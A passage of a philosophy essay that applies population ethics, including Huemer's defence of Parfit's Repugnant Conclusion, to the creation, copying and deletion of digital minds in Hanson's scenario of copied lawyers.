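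Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to very frequent deletion of older minds, since a fully trained mind of the newest edition can replace them immediately. The minds facing deletion would be psychologically mature but very young, and could live for a long time if somebody paid for it. If dying young is a great loss, or is unfair when others live long, these minds have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

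How much a spur loses depends partly on whether she survives in the original, as with the lawyer's copy who faced eviction. If she doesn't, and she wants to go on living when her task ends, then she prefers to exist in the ordinary sense, and her maker created that preference knowing it would be frustrated the same day. Even if she is glad to have been made, she still has a complaint about being deleted.

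### The Repugnant Conclusion

One of the best-known problems in population ethics concerns a large population whose lives are just good enough to accept. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit derived the conclusion that for any world of very happy people, a world of people with lives barely worth living would be better if it contained enough of them. He could not accept this, and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that we should accept it.

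Huemer compares these worlds, where a welfare of 0 is neutral:

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | all the people in A+, at 3 | 300 million |

The argument goes as follows.

1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living.
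2. Z is better than A+, because the same people exist in both, and Z has more total welfare, a higher average and more equality.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Huemer supports the first step with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it for their own sake. The original million would prefer A+ because they are happier there, and the 99 million would prefer it because they would rather live at 1 than not live at all. He supports the last step partly by arguing that somebody who prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first could be led to pay for endless exchanges that keep returning her to where she started.

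Huemer also tries to explain why the conclusion seems wrong. When we compare A with Z, we may imagine living in each and prefer to be one of the happy million. That ignores the vast number of people who exist only in Z. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a hundred million people may not seem very different from one million.

These explanations may account for some of the resistance to Z, but they apply less well to Hanson's scenario. Someone can object to 80 copies living on 20 each without imagining a large number, and an onlooker who will never be a copy isn't choosing a life for herself. But the objection might come from sympathy for the displaced lawyers, so the version in which the owners compensate the lawyers is a fairer test.

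Suppose the owners pay each of the first lawyers 82. The lawyers then have 102 each, and the owners keep 3,360, compared with 200 before any copying. If more income makes people better off, everyone who existed before the copying gains. If the 80 copies also have lives worth living, the change resembles the step from A to A+. Without the payments, the first lawyers would be worse off than before, so the change would not resemble that step.

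### Allowing each copy without preferring the crowd

A defender of the claim doesn't have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The claim is about whether someone may create a mind, while the Repugnant Conclusion is about which of two worlds is better. A defender can therefore hold that creating each copy wrongs nobody and still think that 20 prosperous lawyers were a better outcome than 100 poor ones.

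A defender of creating these minds can hold that a mind's preference to exist only removes its grounds for complaint. That view gives her no reason to think that a larger population is better. If she thinks the preference also counts in favour of creating the mind, as Hanson's "should exist" suggests, she has accepted much of what Huemer needs to defend the Repugnant Conclusion. Hanson told Hughes that this conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

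Refusing to count the new people's lives as a benefit does not refute Huemer. He points out that A+ is better even if only the original million count, because they all gain. Anyone who denies that Z is better than A must reject one of his other steps, or say that A and A+ are incomparable even though everyone in A would gain. The second option has the same difficulty as the case of Jane and Janice, in which adding a happy person prevents someone else's gain from making the world better.

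Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not commit anyone to the claim either. Suppose the hardware for 80 copies with a welfare of 3 each could instead run 40 copies with a welfare of 10 each. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would prefer the 40 copies (a total of 400) to the 80 (a total of 240). If nobody else were affected, she would say it was wrong to make the 80, even if all of them were glad to exist and paid for their existence.

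The council that allowed the earlier cottages may still refuse the eighty-first. Each new copy lowers every worker's wage by only 1, so no single copy ruins the first lawyers, but they have reason to ask for a limit on the total. The limit would have to apply before the next copy exists, because once she exists she needs her 20 as much as the others do.
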